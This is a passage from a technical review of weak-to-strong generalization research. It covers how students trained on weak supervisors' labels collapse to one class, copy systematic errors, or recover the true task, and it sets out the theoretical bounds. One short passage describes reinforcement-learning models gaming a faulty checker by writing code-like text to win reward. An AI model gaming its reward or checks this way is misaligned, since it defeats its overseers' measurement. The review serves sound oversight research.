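|---|---|---|
| True 1s that get the label 1 | 97% | 52% |
| True 0s that get the label 1 | 93% | 48% |
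| Share of all labels that are 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Supervisor accuracy | 52% | 52% |
| Student's probability of 1 for true 1s | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Student's probability of 1 for true 0s | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Student accuracy with a cut-off at 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| PGR, with a ceiling of 100% | −4% | 100% |
| Agreement between student and supervisor | 95% | 52% |

Cross-entropy is lowest when the probability the student gives to label 1 for each class matches how often the supervisor gives that class the label 1. Under B, those frequencies fall on either side of 0.5, so a student that answers with the more likely label is always right, although 48% of its training labels were wrong. Under A, both frequencies are far above 0.5, so the student always answers 1 and scores two points below its supervisor.

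Supervisor A's labels are at least as informative as B's. Of the few examples that A labels 0, 70% really are 0s, whereas B's labels are at most 52% reliable. The student has learned the difference between the classes from A's labels, but its answers do not reflect this.

By the same reasoning, a student trained on hard labels for a balanced task gives every example the more common label whenever that label's share exceeds the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor has accuracy a and gives the label 1 to a share s of all examples. It then gives that label to a share s + a − 0.5 of the true 1s and s − a + 0.5 of the true 0s. When s is greater than a, the second share is above one half, so the student labels the true 0s as 1 too.

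For a supervisor that is 52% accurate, a 53-to-47 split between its labels is enough to cause this. GPT-2, at about 65% on the balanced SciQ data, would have to give more than 65% of the examples the same label. Whatever the supervisor's size, its labels can be much more skewed before this happens if it is accurate than if it is near chance. But even a supervisor that is 70% accurate would produce a student at 50%, 20 points below its own accuracy, if it gave 75% of the examples the same label.

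### Moving the cut-off

The student trained by A scores every true 1 above every true 0, so its AUC, which measures ranking, is 1, the maximum. Labeling the higher-scoring half of the examples 1 and the rest 0 makes every answer correct. Placing the cut-off at the median requires no true labels, only the knowledge that the classes are balanced.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this result. The main assumption is that the supervisor's errors depend only on the true class. Supervisor A, for instance, must be equally likely to mislabel every true 0, whether easy or hard. If the supervisor also gives the label 1 more often to true 1s than to true 0s, its errors change the probabilities that a student should learn but not their order.

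The most accurate cut-off is then halfway between the two label frequencies, which is 0.95 for A and 0.5 for B. When the classes are balanced, this is also the overall share of examples labelled 1, so researchers can calculate it from the weak labels alone. Menon and colleagues show that this works mainly for balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes. For most other measures, finding the best cut-off requires some knowledge of the supervisor's error rates. On a balanced test set, balanced error is the share of wrong answers, so researchers can find the best cut-off for ordinary accuracy in the same way.

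A median cut-off can cause errors when the true classes are unbalanced. If only 20% of the examples are true 1s, even a student that ranks them perfectly would label half of all examples 1, and 30% of its answers would be wrong. Supervisor A's average label would then be 0.938, which still lies between the student's two scores, so using it as the cut-off would separate the classes perfectly.

Another remedy is to discard surplus 1s until the weak labels are balanced. With A, this leaves only a tenth of the data, but the remaining labels are about 60% accurate. A student trained on them would learn probabilities of about 0.63 for true 1s and 0.41 for true 0s, so the usual cut-off would work.

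In practice, a supervisor's errors rarely depend only on the true class, because some examples are harder than others. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) relaxes that assumption and shows that the order is still correct under a broad range of errors that vary between examples. Other errors can change the order. For example, if A gave its rare 0s mainly to short questions, a student that learned to use length would rank the examples partly by length, and changing the cut-off would not fix the ranking.

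### Why accuracy and AUC can disagree

In the example, the student trained by A has a PGR of −4% by accuracy and 100% by AUC. If only AUC is reported, a student that gives every example the same answer can look like a complete success.

The choice of measure also matters when researchers use held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training. A student that always answers 1 has 95% accuracy against A's labels, while a student that is always right has 52%, so a stopping rule based on accuracy would select the useless student. A rule based on AUC would select the better student, because a perfect ranking scores about 0.61 against the same labels and a constant answer scores 0.5.

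### Soft labels reduce the problem

Supervisor A does so much damage partly because its labels are hard. Suppose it gave well-calibrated probabilities instead. It would give 0.51 to the examples it now labels 1, because 51% of them are true 1s, and 0.30 to those it now labels 0, because 30% of them are true 1s. These probabilities would average 0.504 for true 1s and 0.496 for true 0s. A student that learned these averages would be right every time with the usual cut-off of 0.5, even though 95% of the supervisor's hard labels are the same.

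This works for any calibrated supervisor that does better than chance on balanced classes. Its probabilities average 0.5 overall and are higher on average for true 1s than for true 0s, so the first average must be above 0.5 and the second below it. OpenAI's weak labels were well calibrated, which may have protected its language tasks from this kind of failure.

The protection fails easily when the supervisor is near chance. In the example, the two averages are less than one percentage point apart, so a calibration error of half a point would put both on the same side of 0.5. Even then, the soft labels keep the averages in the same order, and a median cut-off can recover the task. If a supervisor gives every example the same hard label, the labels contain no information about the classes, so no cut-off can recover the task.

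### Balancing in the published experiments

OpenAI's language datasets were balanced, so a supervisor could not do well by always giving the same answer. This helps guard against skewed weak labels but does not rule them out, because a supervisor can still favour one answer when both are equally common in the data.

The confidence loss adds a correction during the student's training by rounding the top half of each batch to 1, which amounts to a cut-off at the median. If a student trained by A already ranked the examples correctly, this rule would reinforce the right answer for all of them. A cut-off at 0.5 would instead reinforce the answer 1 for every example.

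Burns and colleagues report that the balancing rule had little or no effect for most pairs of models and datasets but significantly improved results in a few settings. If skewed labels were rare but harmful, they would produce this pattern, but the result alone does not show that they caused it.

Burns and colleagues saw negative results with simpler confidence losses when the training data were highly imbalanced or when they left out the balancing rule. A likely reason is that a term that only rewards probabilities far from 0.5 also rewards a student for confidently putting every example in the same class.

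The study counts half of each batch as positive, while OpenAI's released code, by Burns and colleagues, matches the share of positive predictions in each batch to the average weak label. The two rules agree when soft labels average 0.5. With A's hard labels, the code would count 95% of each batch as positive. Even if the student ranked every example correctly, only 55% of the answers reinforced by the loss would be right, compared with all of them under the study's rule.

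The code's rule is better when the true classes are unbalanced, and Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the class shares from the supervisor's predictions in that case. But the weak labels can be skewed either because the true classes are unbalanced or because the supervisor favors one label. Menon and colleagues note that corrupted labels do not in general reveal the true class shares, so someone without any true labels may not know which rule to use.

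EleutherAI also used a median cut-off in its confidence loss. Its models processed one example at a time, so it used the median of the latest 32 predictions instead of the median of a batch. EleutherAI used AUC to report results and to decide when to stop training, so its findings are robust to a badly placed cut-off. However, the positive PGR on 21 datasets does not rule out that some students gave nearly every example the same answer.

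### Few direct observations

Published counts of how often tiny supervisors assign each label are hard to find, as are confusion matrices, which show how often a model gives each answer for each true class. Agreement between student and supervisor can't replace these figures, because it can be high either when the student has copied the supervisor's judgement on each example or when both give nearly every example the same label.

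The closest published example of such skewed labels is in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025), which used large language models to label text datasets whose true classes were balanced. The models' labels were nearly balanced on IMDB and AG News. On Amazon Review, Yelp Review and Yahoo Answers, the most common label appeared about twice as often as the least common. A method that gave less weight to labels it classified as wrong still performed well on these datasets.

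That is much less skewed than supervisor A's labels. Even so, if the supervisor gave hard labels and was less than 67% accurate, a two-to-one split on a balanced yes-or-no task would be enough to produce a student that always predicts the same class. Other near-chance supervisors might split their labels more evenly or less evenly than these language models did.

The strongest sign that a student in a weak-to-strong experiment learned to predict only one class is indirect. Lang and colleagues trained a student on GPT-2's BoolQ labels with the confidence loss, and it scored 62.2%, the same to the nearest tenth as Bui and Wang's collapsed models on that task. Lang and colleagues used OpenAI's released code, which does not rebalance BoolQ. If GPT-2 answered "yes" to almost every question, the confidence loss would have pushed the student towards doing the same.

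This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A student that gave a mixture of answers could also score 62.2%, and the published accuracy does not show how many of its answers were "yes". If the explanation is correct, the student scored below GPT-2 because it defaulted to the more common answer, and a better cut-off might have recovered some of what it had learned.

Groups of examples can be imbalanced as well as labels. The theoretical study *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the student's gain shrinks when a minority group's share of the data the supervisor labels differs from its share of the data the supervisor trained on. Balancing the classes would not necessarily remove this mismatch, because each class can contain several groups.

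Published results may omit some one-class supervisors. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), a study of finetuning, counts a run as failed if it performs close to or below the level of always choosing the most common class, and it leaves failed runs out of its averages. This is reasonable when comparing finetuning methods, but applying it to weak supervisors would remove the cases in which skewed labels are most likely. Reporting the share of each weak label next to the supervisor's accuracy would add only one number per yes-or-no task. For hard labels on balanced data, it would show whether to expect a one-class student.

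## Experiments that change the errors but not the accuracy

Two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students because of skewed labels, or because one supervisor's mistakes are easier for the student to predict. If a small model gets every long question wrong, for example, a larger model can learn to do the same. When the mistakes follow no pattern, the student has nothing to copy, and over many examples the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues tested this by building sets of weak labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways.

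### Agreement between student and supervisor

A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. If they agree more often than that, they must share some mistakes. After naive finetuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy on language tasks, chess and reward modelling.

On a yes-or-no task, agreement and the two accuracies are enough to work out how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeats:

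share of mistakes repeated = 1/2 + (agreement − student accuracy) / (2 × (1 − supervisor accuracy))

Suppose the supervisor scores 62%, the student scores 69%, and they agree on 75% of the test examples. The student then repeats about 58% of the supervisor's mistakes. It also gets wrong about 15% of the examples the supervisor got right, so its gain is only seven points.

By the same formula, a student repeats fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes when its agreement with the supervisor is lower than its own accuracy. Burns and colleagues saw this in a handful of settings where the confidence loss worked best. Those students had learned the true answers better than the labels they trained on. In general, the confidence loss lowered agreement mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong.

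Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them and this comparison used no early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. But at least part of the trend arises because more capable students answer more questions correctly. On a yes-or-no task, a student that correctly answers a question the supervisor got wrong has not repeated the mistake. A student can also share a mistake without having copied it, because a question that misleads a small model may mislead a large one too. The ceiling model is not trained on the weak labels, so the share of the supervisor's mistakes that it also makes would show how much of the overlap is due to hard questions.

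Agreement does show that the errors of real small models are not random, because it often exceeded the supervisor's accuracy in these experiments. If a supervisor gave the true answer except for random flips, the best prediction of its labels on new examples would be the true answer, so agreement could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy, apart from sampling error.

### Overfitting on the language tasks

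The students learned many of these errors late in training, which often lowered their accuracy on true labels, as it did in reward modelling. Stopping each student at its most accurate step gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to held-out weak labels.

Early stopping based on weak labels recovers only about a third of the loss. This rule counts the supervisor's mistakes as correct, so a student that has started to learn them still appears to be improving.

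Overfitting was worse when the student was much larger than its supervisor. In those cases, choosing when to stop training using ground-truth labels instead of weak labels added about 15 points of PGR with naive finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. If the supervisor's accuracy is 62% and the ceiling is 90%, 15 points of PGR equal about four points of accuracy. This is a large improvement for the smallest supervisors, where naive PGR was around 20% to 30%, but it would still leave more than half of the gap unrecovered.

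### Supervisors built from the student's own features

Burns and colleagues replaced finetuning with linear probes on SciQ to control how easy the supervisor's errors were to copy. They ran the questions through a mid-sized model of the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations for each question as a long list of numbers, or features. The student and supervisors were all logistic regressions, but the student could use every feature, while each supervisor could use only the first k.

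The student can reproduce any of these supervisors exactly by giving zero weight to the features that the supervisor lacks. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples with true labels, then gave hard labels to another 13,000, which the students trained on. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were correct. Agreement did not reach 100%, probably because the students had limited data and only a light penalty on large weights (regularization).

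Burns and colleagues then discarded the supervisors' predictions and flipped true labels at random until the accuracy was the same as before, so that only which examples were mislabeled changed. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels.

In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from the supervisor that used 300 features. The students' accuracy ended up close to what the supervisor's had been before the flips. The students had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

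Three invented supervisors, all 65% accurate, show how much this matters. The last column gives the accuracy of a student that copies all of its supervisor's systematic errors but none of its random ones.

| Accuracy before random flips | Share of labels flipped at random | Accuracy of the weak labels | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0% | 65% | 65% |
| 75% | 20% | 65% | 75% |
| 100% | 35% | 65% | 100% |

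A real student would usually get different results from those in the table, because it may not remove all the noise and its own knowledge may override some systematic errors. But you can't tell from the labels' accuracy which row applies.

Burns and colleagues added random noise to real weak labels on the language tasks, which should make the labels harder to copy. The students did reproduce the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but they did not end up more accurate. The mixed case may also explain this result, because added noise does not remove the systematic errors, and a student that averages out the noise is still left with them.

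### Moving the errors to different examples

The probe experiment used one dataset and very simple students. In a broader test with finetuned models, Burns and colleagues started from the true labels of several language datasets and flipped as many as a real weak supervisor had got wrong. They chose the examples to flip in five ways:

- at random;
- the longest prompts, measured in characters;
- the shortest prompts;
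- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident;
- the examples on which the ceiling model was correct and most confident.

The students' results varied enormously between these label sets and the real supervisor's labels, even though all of them had the same accuracy.

Flipping the labels on the longest prompts creates errors that are easy to learn. If the labels are 60% accurate, the longest 40% of prompts all have the wrong label. Because most labels are still right, a student that doesn't use length can learn the true task. But a student that uses length can fit every label by learning the task for short prompts and its opposite for long ones, and it will score 60% against the true labels. The outcome depends on whether the student learns the length rule before training stops.

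Labels can also be flipped based on the ceiling model's confidence. Wrong labels on its most confident correct answers contradict what the large model has learned best, so a student trained to fit them has to unlearn it, while wrong labels on uncertain examples contradict little of what the model has learned.

Agreement during training changed differently with each kind of error. With a real supervisor's labels, students often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, students began to learn the mistakes much sooner. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training because they learned from the correct labels without fitting the wrong ones. The real supervisors' errors therefore seem to lie between random flips and a simple length rule, though the comparison doesn't show how close they are to either.

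### Putting the weak label in the prompt

In the most extreme experiment, Burns and colleagues added a line to every prompt, giving the weak label ("correct" or "incorrect") as the user's opinion and asking what the model thought. The student could then match its supervisor by repeating one word of the prompt, while the supervisor, its accuracy and the training labels stayed the same.

| Training method | Original tasks, PGR | Weak label in the prompt, PGR |
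|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

With a supervisor at 62% and a ceiling of 90%, a PGR of 0.002 is a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The figure for the confidence loss has a margin of ±0.108, so the average gain may also be zero. However, Burns and colleagues report that the method still worked to some degree on several tasks.

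The confidence loss was phased in gradually, which may explain why it did so little. A student can learn very quickly to repeat a word, so by the time the loss gives weight to the student's own predictions, they are probably copies of the weak labels.

Few real tasks include the supervisor's answer in the question, but many contain a feature that is easier to notice than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets often lack such features, which makes results look too good. They built datasets with these features and tested methods that train a model without labels or with labels for easy examples only. None performed reliably well, and combining them only partly helped. These methods don't use a weak supervisor, but like weak-to-strong training, they depend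 on the truth being prominent in what the large model has learned.

### Evidence from later experiments

Since 2023, several groups have compared different kinds of errors at the same error rate. Most of them did not use a small language model as the supervisor, so their results are only indirect evidence about tiny supervisors.

Khan and Misri (2026) ran the closest test with a text model in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They finetuned a model with about 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. In one run, they replaced about a fifth of the 2,818 training labels with random wrong options, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. In another, each wrong label was the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one. These consistent errors lowered accuracy by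 7.4 points.

The corrupted labels can stand in for a weak supervisor. The label accuracies below follow from the number of labels Khan and Misri changed. The ceiling is 86.9%, the model's accuracy with clean labels.

| Errors | Accuracy of the labels | Student | Absolute gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, about 20% | 80.6% | 83.5% | 2.9 | 46% |
| Consistent, about 20% | 80.6% | 79.4% | −1.2 | −19% |
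| Random, about 40% | 60.9% | 78.1% | 17.2 | 66% |

The student was less accurate than its labels when the errors were consistent and more accurate when they were random. It also gained most from the least accurate labels. Each row is a single run, but four runs with clean labels differed by only a tenth of a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the first two rows.

Part of that contrast depends on having several options. If a message could belong to any of twelve topics, random errors are spread over eleven wrong topics and the right one still stands out. Consistent errors all favor the same wrong topic. A yes-or-no task has only one wrong answer, so errors can differ only in which examples they fall on. Khan and Misri also did not test consistent errors that were implausible, so the damage might come from the wrong options being easy to confuse with the right ones.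 They chose those wrong options using the test examples, which could exaggerate the effect.

Replacing random errors with a real model's errors can make a student worse or better. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, with randomly flipped labels at the same error rate. On tissue slides and skin lesions, students trained with BiomedCLIP's labels did worse, by 0.08 to 0.20 in AUC. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, they did better, by 0.03 to 0.04. BiomedCLIP could tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, which is informative about many diseases at once, so even its wrong labels contained useful information. This was not a weak-to-strong experiment, because the students were image classifiers smaller than BiomedCLIP and also had some true labels.

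More evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and an automatic checker rewards those it accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on arithmetic problems using a checker with built-in faults. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" drove accuracy to almost zero, because the models learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number.

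Two of their results show that a checker's effect on training doesn't depend only on how many errors it makes or whether they are systematic. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made strictly fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it led to worse training. Another checker systematically rejected correct answers in a certain format, but it did little lasting harm because the models learned to use another format.

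*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* may overstate the danger for weak-to-strong training. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on its own outputs, so it can find ones that the checker wrongly accepts and learn to produce more like them. A student trained on a fixed set of labels can copy the mistakes in those labels, but it has no way to find new ones during training.

Errors can also occur together without being predictable to a student. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short programs and flipped test results with a probability of 10% in four ways. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached a final score of 0.884 with clean results, 0.883 when all the results for a problem flipped together, and 0.852 when each result flipped separately. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem. A joint flip reverses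 the whole comparison, but this happens only about one time in ten, and the other comparisons stay correct. Separate flips can distort the comparison for any problem. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a problem came up, so there was no lasting pattern for the model to learn. Some of the settings had only one or two runs.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their frequency. The survey includes both of these experiments, so it is not independent support for them, but many of the other studies show the same pattern.

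### Why a tiny supervisor's accuracy is not enough

These results offer a possible reason why GPT-2's student gained much more on SciQ than on BoolQ, although GPT-2 was about equally accurate on both. If GPT-2's errors followed a simple pattern on BoolQ but not on SciQ, the student would have copied them more easily on BoolQ. Labels skewed toward one answer would be one such pattern. Alternatively, the student's pretraining may have prepared it less well for BoolQ. Lang and colleagues' accuracies alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

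Small models might be especially prone to predictable errors if they rely on superficial cues, for example by always choosing the shorter response on the harmlessness dataset RAIL. The student would learn far more from an equally accurate supervisor whose mistakes were scattered.

The difference is largest when accuracy is near chance. Suppose two supervisors are 52% accurate on a balanced task. One gives the true answer with random flips, and the other follows a cue, such as length, that is right 52% of the time. More labels help the first supervisor's student because the random errors gradually cancel out, but the second supervisor's student only gets better at following the cue. The accuracies alone give no reason to prefer either supervisor.

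What counts as predictable also depends on the student. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, argues that labels with the same error rate can have different effects, depending on whether the errors fall on questions the student already gets wrong. Errors that match the student's own will reinforce them. This fits the finding in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that students gained less from supervisors that resembled them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a more general condition for gains, which is that the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making further errors.

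Accuracy is still informative. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the correlation between supervisors' accuracy ranking and their ranking by usefulness to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they were structured. The supervisors were artificial, and Li and Cai leave open how often real ones behave this way.

The same reservation applies to most of the evidence, because Burns and colleagues constructed the errors in their probe, relabelling and prompt experiments to be unusually easy or unusually hard to copy. They point out that random noise makes good results easy to get but imitates human mistakes poorly. A real model's label is a fixed function of the input, so its errors are never strictly random. They act like random noise only when the student cannot learn the function from its examples. With more examples or a different student, the same errors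 might become predictable.

A real tiny supervisor's errors could lie anywhere between the two extremes, and their position could vary by task. The student's agreement with the supervisor on held-out examples gives some indication of where they lie. If a supervisor is 52% accurate and its student matches 90% of its labels on new examples, nearly all of the labels follow a pattern that the student has found. If the student matches only 52%, either the errors look random to it or it has learned little from the labels. Its accuracy on true labels would show which.

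Burns and colleagues also warn that their main results may be too optimistic for the problem they study. Their students had no particular practice at predicting small models' answers. Future models that learn from large amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting human answers, including the wrong ones, so human supervision would more closely resemble the experiment with the label in the prompt.

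## What theory predicts for supervisors close to random guessing

Few published experiments use a near-chance supervisor, so the most precise predictions about such supervisors come from mathematics. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) prove that when a supervisor's accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows, its student either approaches perfect accuracy or ends up guessing too. The outcome depends on how many weak labels the student receives and how prominent the task is in its features.

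### Perfect accuracy or guessing

In Wu and Sahai's model, each example is a long list of random numbers, or features, and the true label is the sign of one of them. The features stand for what a model learned in pretraining, and finetuning only sets the weights of a linear classifier on top of them. A small group of features, including the one that decides the label, varies more than the rest, and this group stands out more for the student than for the supervisor. The supervisor's features are a rescaled subset of the student's, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly.

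The supervisor learns from n true labels and then gives hard labels to m new examples, which are used to train the student. Both models use the smallest weights that fit all their training labels exactly, which is the solution gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero.

Wu and Sahai express every quantity as a power of n. The student has n^p features, of which n^r are favored, and each favored feature has about n^(p − q − r) times the variance of an ordinary one. For a given p, a larger q + r means that the task stands out less. The supervisor has its own values, marked here with a w. If m = n^u, the student approaches perfect accuracy when

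u > (q_w + r_w) − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and approaches 50% when u is below that threshold. The supervisor itself approaches 50% when p_w + 1 < 2(q_w + r_w). The theorem also sets upper limits on u, because it does not cover students with too many weak labels.

For example, let p = 2 and r = 0.3 for both models, with q = 0.9 for the student and 1.4 for the supervisor. The favored features then have about n^0.8 times the ordinary variance for the student, but only n^0.3 times for the supervisor. The supervisor guesses because 3 is less than 3.4. The threshold for the student is 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1, so the student also guesses when trained on n^1.05 weak labels but approaches perfect accuracy with n^1.15. It would need only a little more than n^0.4 true labels to approach perfect accuracy. These exponents leave out constant factors, so they can't be converted into label counts for a real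 experiment.

The proof splits the student's score on a new example into two parts, one proportional to the true feature and one that acts as independent noise. If λ is the size of the first part divided by the size of the second, the student's accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

A λ of 0.06 gives 52%, 1 gives 75% and 10 gives about 97%. The supervisor's labels correlate only faintly with the true feature because its classifier relies mostly on ordinary features. But the true feature has high variance for the student, so it can use that feature to fit the labels with small weights. The student spreads the errors over a huge number of ordinary features, which contribute little to its score on a new example. The student needs many weak labels because the faint correlation must stand out from the accidental correlations of the other favored features.

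The student therefore fits every wrong label it trains on but can still be right on new examples, which is called "benign overfitting". This requires the student to have better features than the supervisor. If the two models have identical features and the supervisor performs at chance, the student does too, however many weak labels it gets. The supervisor must also be slightly better than chance at any finite size, because purely random labels give the student nothing to learn.

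Wu and Sahai also ran simulations with 50 true labels and up to about 160 weak ones. The student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels instead of jumping from 50% to 100%. A simpler classifier that averages the examples in each class did considerably better than the one that fits every label. Averaging is much like the first few steps of gradient descent, so this result agrees with the benefit of early stopping in real experiments.

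OpenAI's language results partly fit the successful phase, since students outperformed their supervisors. But the smallest supervisors' students recovered only about 20% to 30% of the performance gap, while the theory predicts full recovery. Wu and Sahai attribute such intermediate results to finite data and to tasks that do not align with a single prominent feature.

The chess and reward-model results fit the guessing phase poorly. A guessing student's accuracy would fall to chance, but these students stayed close to their supervisors' accuracy and agreed with them more often than the supervisors were right, which looks more like imitation. Wu and Sahai expect, but do not prove, that imitation occurs if the supervisor relies on a feature that is moderately prominent for the student, or if there are far more weak labels than features.

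The model also rules out failures caused by skewed labels. Its features are symmetric around zero and its classifiers have no constant term, so the weak labels are always evenly split between the classes.

### Why scores for every class help

With two classes, giving the student the supervisor's real-valued scores instead of hard labels changes only constant factors in Wu and Sahai's model. The type of label matters more when there are many classes.

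In a task with many classes, a conventional label names a single class. With 100 equally common classes and 10,000 examples, each class is named only about 100 times. Wu and Sahai compare this with multilabel supervision, where the supervisor answers yes or no for every class. In their model, each answer is "yes" about half the time, so the student gets about 5,000 positive examples of each class. The task becomes 100 yes-or-no problems, and the condition for success is the same as for a single yes-or-no problem.

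They argue that a student can also use these answers to pick the single best class. In some cases, it then succeeds with weak multilabels where the same number of correct single-class labels would fail. Correct labels can be less useful than near-random ones because each class appears in so few of them. A supervisor's logits, its raw scores for all classes, similarly contain information about every class, most of which is lost in a hard label. They prove the multilabel result but only sketch the step to picking a single class.

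This suggests that single-move labels should be especially limiting in chess, where dozens of moves may be possible. OpenAI's near-zero PGR with the smallest chess supervisors fits this prediction, but the Qwen3 students recovered most of the gap from single-move labels even though over 90% of those labels were wrong. Nobody has compared single-move labels with a tiny supervisor's full list of move probabilities on the same chess puzzles, so it is unclear how much the full list would add.

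### Disagreement sets a limit on the gain

A student that copies a poor supervisor closely cannot be much better than it. In their 2025 study of GPT-2 and Pythia reward models, Yao and colleagues turn this into a bound:

|student error − supervisor error| ≤ C × √disagreement

Here C is an unspecified positive constant. Both errors are KL divergences from the true labelling, and disagreement is the divergence between supervisor and student, which naive finetuning minimises. Because of the square root, four times as much disagreement allows only twice as much change in error. The bound limits both increases and decreases in error, so disagreement allows either a gain or a loss.

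For yes-or-no accuracy, the limit is simpler and has no constant. The student's accuracy can differ from the supervisor's by at most the share of questions on which they disagree. If a supervisor scores 52% and the student gives the same answer 95% of the time, the student scores at most 57%. The student of a near-chance supervisor can be accurate only if it disagrees with nearly half of the supervisor's answers.

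The same study shows that, on a yes-or-no task, the student's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) can differ from the supervisor's by at most √(1 − e^(−disagreement)). This bound is loose, since a disagreement of 0.01 still allows a difference of 10 percentage points. But a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have the same calibration and accuracy.

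All three sets of findings are compatible with these bounds, but that is weak evidence for the bounds because they allow such a wide range of results. The bounds do account for the decline of reward models late in training. As a student fits the weak labels more closely, the range of accuracies it can have narrows towards the supervisor's accuracy.

### When disagreement guarantees a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions under which disagreement always helps. They study regression, where the models predict numbers and squared differences measure error. The misfit is the student's remaining squared error on the weak labels after training, and their main result is

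student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.50 and the misfit is 0.20, the student's error is at most 0.30. This result requires the set of functions the student can choose from to be convex, which means that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in it. Linear functions on fixed features meet this condition. The set must also contain the true function (an assumption called realizability), and the student must find the function in the set that best fits the weak labels across the whole population of examples.

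The proof treats each function as a point and the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between their points. Training moves the student to the point in its set that is closest to the supervisor. The truth is also in this set, and because the set is convex, so is the whole line segment from the student to the truth. If the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step along that segment would bring the student closer to the supervisor, which is impossible because the student is already the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras's theorem the supervisor's squared distance from the truth is at least the student's squared distance from the truth plus the squared distance between student and supervisor.

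The misfit result is compatible with the disagreement bound because it gives a minimum gain, while the bound gives a maximum. Suppose the supervisor's squared error is 0.50 and the misfit is only 0.01. Under Charikar and colleagues' conditions, the student gains at least 0.01, and the triangle inequality, which serves as the disagreement bound for squared error, limits the gain to about 0.13. If the misfit is zero, both results give a gain of zero. Unlike the disagreement bound, the misfit result assumes that the student disagrees only because its set of functions contains nothing closer to the supervisor, and that kind of disagreement always brings the student nearer the truth.

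When a supervisor is close to chance, a guaranteed gain in squared error can mean very little. Suppose the true labels are +1 and −1 and the supervisor is right 52% of the time, with errors that look random to the student. The supervisor's squared error is 1.92. The student's best fit is 0.04 times the true label, which has a misfit of about 1.00 and a squared error of 0.92. The gain is large, but a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.00, almost as low as the student's. Squared error also understates how well the student classifies, since its predictions always have the correct sign and its accuracy is therefore 100%.

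Charikar and colleagues tested their result by predicting properties of molecules. The student was a 12-layer transformer, and the supervisors were two-layer transformers with 8 to 96 units per layer and much less pretraining. The table compares the students' actual errors with the largest error the theorem would allow under ideal conditions, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

| Supervisor width | Solubility: largest error allowed | Solubility: actual error | Lipophilicity: largest error allowed | Lipophilicity: actual error |
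|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 3.42 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 3.44 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.07 |

Every student's error exceeded the limit, which was negative in one case. The theorem for realistic conditions adds error terms for limited data and for a true function outside the set the student can represent, and these terms were evidently large. On solubility, the limit was furthest off for the two smallest supervisors, whose students had almost twice the error of the student trained by the next larger supervisor. Supervisor size mattered much less on lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The language tasks also differed greatly in how much harm a tiny supervisor did.

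The misfit result requires realizability. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of the two models, so that the student had the worse features, the misfit matched the amount the student lost. On OpenAI's language tasks, larger students disagreed more with their supervisors and gained more, which is consistent with the result. In chess and reward modelling, larger students also disagreed more but gained almost nothing, so at least one of the result's conditions must fail there.

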